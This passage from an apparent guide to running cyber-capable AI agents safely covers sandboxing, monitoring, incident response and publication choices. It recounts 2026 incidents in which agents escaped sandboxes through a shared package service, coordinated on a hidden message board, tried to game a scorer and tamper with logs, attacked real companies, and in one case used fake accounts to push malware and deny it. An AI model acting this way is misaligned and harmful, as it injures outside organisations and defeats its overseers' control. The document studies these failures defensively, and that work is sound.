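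Separate hardware means a physical computer that the group uses for nothing else. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine finds no private files, because nobody keeps any on that computer.

These four layers limit what an agent can reach on the machine where it runs. They do not block network connections that the group has left open, so an agent in a flawless virtual machine can still attack a company over the internet. The firewalls and gateways that form the network boundary must prevent this by controlling which connections are allowed. Their rules belong on a device outside the agent's machine, because an agent that takes over the machine can change any rules stored there.

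AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes three kinds of sandbox that evaluators can choose from when testing models with Inspect, AISI's open-source framework. Docker Compose runs a few containers together and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes runs more complex environments and adds or removes containers as demand changes. Proxmox runs virtual machines and is intended for high-risk evaluations. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, adopt the sandboxes.

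A protocol that comes with the toolkit divides isolation into three types. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the machine it runs on, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems. It helps to consider the three separately, because strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. A model that only answers written questions needs almost no host isolation, while a hacking agent needs strong host and network isolation.

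Inspect runs outside the sandbox. It receives the model's requests and sends the commands in, so the sandbox can run without a network. A coding assistant that runs inside the sandbox needs a connection to the model's provider, which is a good reason to prefer scaffolds that run outside it. Even with those scaffolds, the results of each command have to come back out, and AISI expects that agents may one day use such a channel to attack Inspect's own code. The machine that runs the scaffold should therefore hold as little of value as possible.

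### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent, both without the usual classifiers. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

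Each agent ran in its own container without direct internet access. To let agents install software when necessary while keeping them offline, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a service on its research network that supplied copies of public software packages. But Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents shared it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and it became their main way out. It also gave them a place to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

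About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets.

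OpenAI had repaired the same service only days earlier. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw the agents had used and removed the password that new agents would have shared. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again. The repair had addressed one flaw, but agents could still connect to a complex program that had internet access.

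Accounts of the agents' motive differ. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents knew how to produce correct flags. But they expected the scorer to check how the flags had been obtained, and hoped to find clues about this check at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

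METR had better evidence on this point because it could examine the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 run records, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its systems. However, METR relied for much of its analysis on AI tools that it says are often unreliable. If METR is right, keeping the solutions secret would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

Removing impossible tasks might have helped more. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, according to OpenAI. An unsolved task was so nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But a group that drops every unsolved task also loses the ones that would show a new model's progress. To keep them, it needs isolation that still works when an agent gets stuck.

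After the attack, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research environment and required every research workload to run in a small virtual machine. Its new design puts one network barrier at the sandbox and an independent one around the cluster of machines, with controls to stop agents from changing either. High-risk agents get no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a service that provides stored web content when a task requires it.

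Hugging Face also fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. JFrog released a new version of Artifactory, and Willison (2026) points out that the release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

### Permitted services as part of the boundary

OpenAI's containers had no direct internet connection, but they could contact something that had one. Every service that an agent may contact is therefore part of the boundary and has to withstand attack by that agent. These services include package stores, web caches, log collectors and the scorer.

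A group also has to consider what a service lets the agent send. In May, agents in some OpenAI training runs could read web pages through a controlled cache. They used the cache, along with credentials that other people had accidentally made public, to create a repository on Hugging Face. A service for reading the web should block any request that could change something on the remote server.

It is safer to provide no package service. A group can install the packages it expects to need before the run and then remove the sandbox's network connection. Some scores may be too low because the agent can't fetch a tool that nobody foresaw, but the group can add the tool and repeat the run. If agents must install packages as they work, the group can give each run its own copy of the package store, with no onward connection, and delete the copy afterwards. Separate copies also keep agents from finding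 messages left by agents in other runs.

The chief executive of the software company Coder uses a public scale, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. The scale rates how strongly each part of a sandbox enforces its limits. A 0 means no enforcement, and a 1 means the agent can ignore the limits. At 2, software enforces the limit but an operator could reconfigure it, and at 3, the kernel enforces it irreversibly. A 4 means the thing to protect isn't in the sandbox.

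He gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2, based on public information, and argued that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. That is plausible for the network, since an agent can't exploit a package service it can't reach. But the agents also found flaws that OpenAI didn't know about, and good configuration alone doesn't remove those.

### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, while Anthropic's found an open connection to the internet. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. Irregular, an outside contractor, had supplied the test environment for all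 six.

The agents were attempting capture-the-flag challenges about fictional companies, on machines that Anthropic had wrongly described to them as offline.

- In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it.
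- In the sixth, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target. It scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open. It believes both companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time. Anthropic is now making fixes as if it were solely responsible.

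Any group that hires a contractor could adopt the same attitude. The group that decides to run the model should test the connection itself, from inside the contractor's sandbox. The contractor, which may change its settings later, should also test it, because if each relies on the other, the connection may go unchecked.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a sandbox is closed, because few agents misuse an open connection and it can go unnoticed for a long time. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six in which an agent misused one.

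A group also cannot count on the agent to notice that a target is real and stop. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on in all four runs. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

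Clearer instructions would probably have helped. Anthropic thinks its models would likely have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. OpenAI later found that agents on ExploitGym could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products. But if 200 of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack the infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction still leaves two attackers, and in July the agents shared what they found.

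AISI's July incident differs from both cases because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a connection test would not have detected a problem.

### Stronger barriers

By August 2026, a group could no longer assume that an ordinary virtual machine would contain the most capable hacking models, as Dinaburg (2026) warned in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*. A group that runs such models in the virtual machine AISI's toolkit offers for high-risk evaluations therefore needs another barrier behind it. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy gives small virtual machines its top score of 4, but a group should not take that score as assurance that they will contain these models.

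For a small group, the simplest addition is a second computer. The agent's virtual machine runs on the first computer, which has no wireless card and only one network cable, connected to the second. The second computer runs the scaffold and sends requests to the model. An agent that takes over the first computer still has to attack the second through the narrow channel that carries commands and results. This setup costs little for a group running a few agents at a time, but it would be impractical for tens of thousands of agents.

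Large groups have to rely more on several software barriers, as OpenAI now does. These help only if they fail independently. Two firewalls of the same make may have the same flaw, and if two barriers share an administrator password, an agent that obtains it can disable both.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a way to get much of the benefit of a second computer on a single machine. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and a gateway in another. Processor protections keep each virtual machine from reading the other's private memory, and keep the host's operating system out of both.

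The agent's virtual machine has no usable network card or disk. When the agent tries to open a file or a connection, its request goes to a gateway, which carries it out only if a policy that the user wrote beforehand allows it. The agent receives fake passwords, and the gateway substitutes the real ones in requests to approved destinations. The gateway also logs the requests and sends the records to an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection can't open until its record is in the ledger.

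The policy still applies if the agent takes over its entire virtual machine. If the agent also takes over the gateway, the policy no longer protects anything, but the earlier records survive. Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim to detect harmful uses of a permitted service or to close every hidden channel. Airlock alone would not have made OpenAI's arrangement safe, because a policy that allowed requests to Artifactory could still have allowed the harmful ones.

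The main drawback is reduced speed. In the researchers' tests, the link between the two virtual machines carried 51% to 70% less data per second than a link within one machine. File performance fell by less than 15% overall, though small writes could take longer. The researchers expect a limited effect on typical agent tasks.

No group can use Airlock for real work yet, because it depends on security features in a new generation of Arm processors, and no commercial processor had them when the researchers wrote. They confirmed in an emulator that the design worked, and estimated its speed on a cheap development board that imitates the missing features in software. A version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation. For now, a group can apply the same principle by keeping the policy, the passwords and the logs on a machine that the agent doesn't control.

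### Checking for a way out before a run

No check can fully prove that a sandbox is closed. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) points out that even a formal proof covers only the conditions its makers assumed, and the real environment may differ. For example, a proof that OpenAI's containers had no direct internet connection would have been correct, but the agents would still have got out. A group can still show that the routes it knows about are closed, which would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

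The checklist below is this reference's own, based on the incidents above. The group should complete it before any agent starts.

1. List every system that the sandbox can contact, then every system that each of those can contact, and so on. If a chain leads to the internet, break it. Include the scorer and the log collector. Turn off any web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers, because a block on the sandbox's network doesn't affect it.
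2. From the place where the agent's commands will run, try to reach an outside server that the group controls. Try its name and its numerical address, directly and through each permitted service. The server's log should show no visit.
3. Open the connection briefly and confirm that the same requests now arrive. Otherwise a typing mistake in the test could make an open sandbox look closed. Then close the connection and repeat step 2.
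4. Repeat step 2 with administrator control of the container or virtual machine, and again from the host. The network boundary should hold each time.
5. Use every account and key in the sandbox to try to change the firewall's rules or create a machine outside it. After the Hugging Face attack, agents gained enough control of OpenAI's research infrastructure to potentially expose part of it to internet traffic.
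6. Leave a marked file in one run and look for it from another, both while the first is running and after it has ended.
7. Look up every company, website and software package that the task mentions, and replace any name that an outsider owns or could register. Web addresses ending in ".test" are safe, because internet standards reserve them for testing.
8. Have one named person sign and date the results. Repeat the checks after any change to the sandbox's software, its permitted services, the firewall or the contractor's settings.

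A group can also ask an agent to look for a way out of its environment, and OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments. A small group should try this only on separate hardware with the cable to outside networks unplugged. Otherwise, an agent that finds a way out could reach outside systems.

Some routes will survive these checks. During a run, any of the following may mean that the agent has found one:

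- the firewall records a successful connection to an address that isn't on the list;
- a shared service contains files or accounts that no member of staff created;
- a permitted service receives requests that have nothing to do with its purpose, or it slows down or crashes;
- something inside the sandbox scans the internal network;
- the agent's record contains facts that it could not have learned inside the sandbox, such as recent news or details of another run;
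- the agent solves a task that the group believes to be impossible.

OpenAI saw several of these signs before the attack but failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for instance, responders traced a network scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff said the run could continue. Each sign can have a harmless cause, since services also crash for ordinary reasons. But a group can stop the run while it checks for harmless causes, and it loses only a few hours if it finds one.

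## Watching runs, stopping them and telling those affected

Warning signs only help if somebody notices them in time and can stop the run. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the incidents of summer 2026 had different technical causes. In all of them, he says, nobody was monitoring the agents.

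One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 27 June, CyberScoop reports, and staff let the run continue. A group therefore needs monitoring that suits the number and speed of its agents, and a rule for what to do when something looks wrong.

### Four ways to watch an agent

The strictest way to watch a run is to have a person approve every command, as Chauvin did in 2023. No command runs until the person agrees, so approval can prevent harm as well as detect it. This works for one agent in a short session, but today's agents run for much longer. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's lasted 15.4, according to Help Net Security. Their commands are also harder to judge, because those agents built their own tools and a reviewer might have to read a whole program before approving the line that starts it. A reviewer who is tired or doesn't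 understand the commands will probably start approving everything.

Approval still makes sense for rare actions with serious consequences, such as using a password on a live system during an authorised test. But the request has to reach a person, and the software should refuse the action if no person answers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI simulations in which the model often asked for permission before attacking something outside its task. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

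Alerts on network traffic take far less work. The firewall records each connection, and software raises an alarm when one breaks a rule or looks unusual. In a sandbox with no outbound access, any successful connection to the outside is a reason to stop the run. The number of agents makes little difference. Alerts work much less well when agents are allowed to use the open internet, because a harmful connection can look like an ordinary download. Most web traffic is also encrypted, so the firewall can usually record where data went and how much was sent, but not its contents.

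A second model can read the agent's commands during the run. Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, probes it aggressively or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. OpenAI now more closely monitors its agents' tools, actions and chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task (Fortune, 2026).

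A monitor of this kind can keep up with thousands of agents, but it requires running another model and can miss things. AISI warns that monitoring may become less reliable as models get harder to oversee. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI was judging its own products after the event. If the claim is right, OpenAI already had a suitable monitor but had not applied it to its research runs.

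The last way to watch runs is to review their records afterwards. This is too late to prevent harm, but it can find what live monitoring missed and show whom to notify. Software has to do most of the reading when the collection is large. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 96 years, at 1,600 working hours a year. For smaller collections, AISI has released two free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect. AISI says Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

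Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to watch the models throughout the test, according to Dey in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. The organisations must also check beforehand that their systems are secure, and keep the models off the internet by default.

### How many reviewers a project needs

A group can estimate the labour before it starts. The number of people who have to be on duty at any time is

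reviewers = *N* × *a* × *r* × *t* / (60 × *u*),

where *N* is the number of agents running at once, *a* is the number of actions each takes per hour, *r* is the share of actions that a person has to check, *t* is the number of minutes each check takes, and *u* is the share of a reviewer's time that goes into checking.

The table assumes that each agent takes one action a minute, approving a command takes half a minute, investigating an alert takes five minutes, and reviewers can spend three quarters of their time on checks. These figures are illustrative, and a group should replace them with its own. The table rounds up to whole people.

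| Agents at once | Actions per hour | Reviewers to approve every command | Reviewers if 1% of actions raise an alert | Reviewers if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 72,000 | 800 | 80 | 8 |

Approval is already impractical with 20 agents. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages in OpenAI's incident, though not necessarily all at once. At that scale, handling alerts would take 80 people even if the alert rate were 1%.

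Long runs take many hours to supervise. Two reviewers watching 20 agents for 42.6 hours would work about 85 hours between them, partly at night. If the agents share nothing, a group can save labour by starting several runs together so that one person can watch them all. It may also be able to suspend a sealed range overnight, since nothing outside depends on it. Anything with a live connection is harder to suspend, because outside systems keep changing while the agent is paused.

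Making the monitor less sensitive also reduces the work, but it will then miss more harmful actions. A more sensitive monitor will raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are so rare. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would have produced about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for each real one. After dismissing a few hundred false alarms, a reviewer could easily dismiss a real one too.

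A successful connection from a sealed sandbox should stop the run automatically, because it has almost no innocent explanation. If a command merely looks odd, it can go to a reviewer, with the agent paused until the reviewer decides.

In doubtful cases, pausing a run is better than ending it, because false alarms add up over many hours. At one action a minute, a 42.6-hour run contains about 2,560 actions. If the monitor wrongly objects to one action in 10,000, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 23% of such runs. If it wrongly objects to one in 1,000, it will interrupt about 92%. At the higher rate, a group that ended every flagged run would finish very few, and would soon be tempted to switch the monitor off.

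### AISI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI had general security monitoring but none designed to watch its tests. It was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI gave the agents virtual machines with open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had the developers' classifiers switched off.

On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's record within minutes and found that the agent had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI treated this as a security incident, halted every related evaluation and blocked its staff from using the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines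 involved.

Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

Those counts don't give a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because its runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. AISI also says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

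In that effort, the agent apparently mistook an unrelated GitHub project for part of its task, according to excerpts from AISI's technical report that Willison reproduces. It tried to get malicious code into the project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to support the denial.

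AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier. It is also uncertain how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The timeline Willison reproduces covers 34.5 hours. Network monitoring caught only one unusual feature of the traffic, late in the incident. A monitor that read the agent's commands could have detected the problem earlier, for example when the agent created an account or first wrote to a stranger. AISI accepts that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

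Opinions differ on how serious a mistake this was. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was good science and reasonable practice, though purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were off too. Hobbhahn's view is fair to AISI by the standards of early 2026, when such configurations were common, but Willison's is the better guide for anyone planning a test now.

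### AISI's changes since July

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. On 1 October it announced that it had made all three.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and promised to build them into its cyber ranges. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access instead of granting it by default.

**Live monitoring.** New monitoring watches each evaluation as it runs and is meant to flag or block actions outside the task.

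**Test design.** AISI now wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. Its new checks for unsolvable tasks are part of the same change.

AISI describes this work as a first phase, after which it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluations. In August it had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and was planning an independent review with METR, though the two had not yet agreed on its scope. After the simulations with GPT-6 Astra, AISI wrote that incidents are useful for designing tests of later models, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an urgent open question. A live monitor has the same problem if its designers list only the misbehaviour they have already seen.

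On 23 October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack. AISI separates the question of the model's behaviour from that of the test's security, and says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic carried out its own analysis.

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they detect that they are being evaluated. If the models are detecting evaluations, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will act when they don't detect one. Until this is settled, a group has no good reason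 to watch a newer model less closely.

### How long detection took in other incidents

AISI noticed its incident within about three days of the first unsanctioned action, but others took longer. The table covers the 2026 incidents with the clearest dates. The start date for Anthropic's comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

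| Incident | When the agents acted | Who noticed | Time to notice | Notice to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, reviewing old runs in late July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Public disclosure on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI, in August | 1 to 3 months | Australian government on 10 September |
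| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI recognised its own part on 20 July | Up to 4 days for Hugging Face, 11 days for OpenAI | Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July | Up to 3 days | GitHub, before publication on 4 August |
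| OpenAI's models in a test by Irregular | 29 July | Irregular, which reported it to OpenAI | 6 days or less | Public disclosure on 4 August |

The start date of the Hugging Face incident depends on which event one counts from. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the earliest action that Hugging Face recovered took place on 9 July, and the agents entered its production systems on 11 July. OpenAI says the main attack began on 8 July.

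How long OpenAI took to notice the attack was disputed at first. iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a Reuters report in which sources said that OpenAI hadn't noticed for a week. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. The later chronology broadly supports the sources. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI identified the attack on its own package service. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that the two investigations concerned the same attack.

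Hugging Face found the intrusion because its own monitoring was good. A language model sorted the company's security alerts, and a pattern across several of them revealed the attack. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

A research group can't count on its victims to notice that they have been affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Those two might never have known without the review of old runs.

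A first search can also miss some harm. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and later counted a fourth. Its scan of the 9.2 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring about Anthropic's tests, but the scan would have missed any incident without the signs it looked for.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows how much time can pass after a developer learns of a break-in. According to Help Net Security, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in late September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had accessed both public and non-public files.

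The access happened in June, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September. That was 72 to 101 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI discovered it, depending on the exact dates.

Investigators may have needed part of that time to work out what the agent had done. But the owner of a system can begin its own investigation with very little information, and can usually judge what a file contains better than the investigators can. The owner may also need to act quickly, for example to fix the flaw before someone else finds it, or to save logs that it would otherwise delete on schedule.

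The case was one of many, and by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The number doesn't measure how serious each event was, but it shows that a developer searching its old records may have many people to contact and should plan for that before it starts.

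### A procedure for stopping and reporting

The procedure below was written for this reference and draws on what AISI and the developers did in 2026, including what they did too late. A group should write down its own version before the first run, with names and telephone numbers, so that nobody has to look them up during an incident.

1. **Stop.** Anyone on the project may stop a run without asking, and the person on call must do so if a listed warning sign appears. Cut the network connection at a device the agent can't control, then pause the machines. Stop every run that has the same set-up or shares a service with the suspect one.
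2. **Revoke access.** Cancel every password and key the agent held or could have read, including the key to the model. Do this even if the records show no sign that the agent used them.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the disks and memory of the paused machines, the run records and the network logs. Save the exact model version, prompt, scaffold and settings too, with the name of whoever approved the run.
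4. **Establish what the agent reached.** Work only from the project's own records. Nobody should log in to the affected system to look around or clean up, because the group has no more right to be there than the agent had.
5. **Notify the owner.** Send a first message within a day of confirming that the agent reached somebody's system, even if much is still unclear.
6. **Notify the others involved.** These include the model's provider, any contractor that built the test, and any platform the agent used. The institution's security and legal staff need to know at once, and they can decide whether to contact the police, a regulator or the national cyber security agency.
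7. **Search earlier runs.** Look for the same behaviour in every run with the same configuration, then in older projects. Notify any further victims as they come to light.
8. **Resume only with outside agreement.** Someone who doesn't work on the project should confirm that the group has fixed the cause and repeated its isolation checks.

The authority to stop a run matters most when an alert is ambiguous, as at OpenAI on 27 June. The person on call had a reason to let the run continue, because stopping it had a downside and nobody had proved any harm. A written rule removes that pressure. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response, which should also help staff connect events that different teams are investigating. In a group of three people, a shared log of every alert, including dismissed ones, would help in much the same way.

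Groups that use outside testers should agree with them beforehand on when to stop a run. After the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI said it would review its outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions under which they stop a run, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

### Keeping evidence the agent can't alter

Logs have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. METR found that some agents had tried to tamper with logs to make the scorer accept their cheating. Investigators can rely on records more easily if the agent never had access to them, though neither finding means that the surviving records are wrong. For a small project, a separate machine that allows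 new entries but blocks changes to old ones is enough.

Records of the set-up are just as useful as records of the agent's actions. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem in one evaluation scenario. SC Media argues that a tester should be able to say, months later, whether a customer's runs went through a faulty configuration, and that contracts should give customers the right to ask. To do this, the tester must keep a record of the version, settings, approvals and changes for every run. These files are small, and without them a tester who finds a fault can't tell which old runs to search.

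An outsider may also see what the group has overlooked. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how its agents behaved. METR states that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions, other than any noted in its report. A small group can't expect an investigation on this scale, but it can ask another research group to read the relevant records and say publicly whether it agrees.

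### What to tell the owner of an affected system

The first message should say when the agent acted, which of the owner's systems it contacted, which accounts and internet addresses it used, and what it may have read, changed or left behind. It should name a person who can answer questions at any hour and say plainly that a research agent was the cause, so the owner doesn't waste days looking for a criminal.

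The message should go to the owner's security contact through a channel that outsiders can't read, because it may describe a flaw that can still be exploited. If personal data is involved, the owner may have its own legal duties. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to a regulator, so the owner will need whatever facts the group has.

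Platforms can help with the clean-up. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub what had happened and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI published a week after the alert. This order seems reasonable, since publishing first would have publicised the malicious material while it was still online. But people who have received harmful files need a warning on the first day, before any joint plan with the platform is ready.

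### When to resume

Resuming after a narrow repair is risky. OpenAI restarted on 7 July after such a repair, and its agents got back onto the internet the next day. Later pauses were longer. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, and AISI paused for about two months. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after a misconfiguration briefly gave a research model limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred for frontier models.

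None of these pauses proves that the new arrangements are sound. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed, that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. A group should therefore restart with a few runs, in working hours, and with someone watching, even if its precaution level would normally allow fewer restrictions. It can begin with an older model that has already completed the same tests, unless that model caused the trouble. If those runs trigger no unexplained alerts, it can bring back the stronger model and then increase the number of agents.

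## Deciding what to publish and protecting what is withheld

By the end of a project, a group has scores, software, records of its runs and perhaps some working attacks. These differ in how much they help attackers and defenders, so the group can publish some and withhold others. It then has to protect the withheld material against theft.

### What a project produces

| Product | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
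|---|---|---|
| Scores | A guide to which models and scaffolds are worth using | Warning of what attackers may soon be able to do |
| Description of the method | Ideas, though the attacker still has to build the software | Enough detail to question the results and prepare for similar tools |
| Prompts | Much of what makes a simple agent work | A way to repeat the experiment |
| Scaffold code | A working tool that improves with each new model | The same tool, for testing their own systems |
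| Transcripts of runs | Worked examples, and data for training another agent | Evidence for checking the scores, and examples of what an attack looks like |
| Working exploits | Access to any reachable system that still has the flaw | Proof that the flaw is real, and a test for the patch |
| Tuned model | A hacking model without account checks, which nobody can recall | A model they can run privately |

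A few sentences about a flaw can save an attacker most of the work. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 flaws that were public but still present in some systems. The agent exploited 13 of them within five attempts when given their public descriptions, but only one without the descriptions. Newer models are much better at finding flaws on their own, so the gap is probably smaller now. Still, a group should search its paper, figures and transcripts for details of unpatched flaws before publishing.

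Transcripts of an agent's successful runs are useful training data, which is easy to miss because each one looks like a dull list of commands. Wei and colleagues improved their agent by training it on only 33 of its own successful runs, and Zhuo and colleagues list a shortage of good attack data among the main obstacles to training expert hacking agents. A few edited transcripts help readers check a paper, but publishing thousands of successful ones could help someone train a competing agent.

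### From a paper alone to full release

Many researchers who build hacking agents never explain what they decided to release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined 54 papers that introduced such agents. Twenty-one released their code, six printed attack prompts without the code, and four withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons. The other 23 didn't mention availability. More than half of the papers acknowledged that criminals could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it. Only two noted that better models would make their prototype more open to abuse.

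Security conferences are becoming stricter about ethics. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to list their mitigations or, if they have none, the risks that remain. It also expects them to weigh the harms and state their decision to proceed. All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, so waiting until the paper is finished to decide what to release may be too late.

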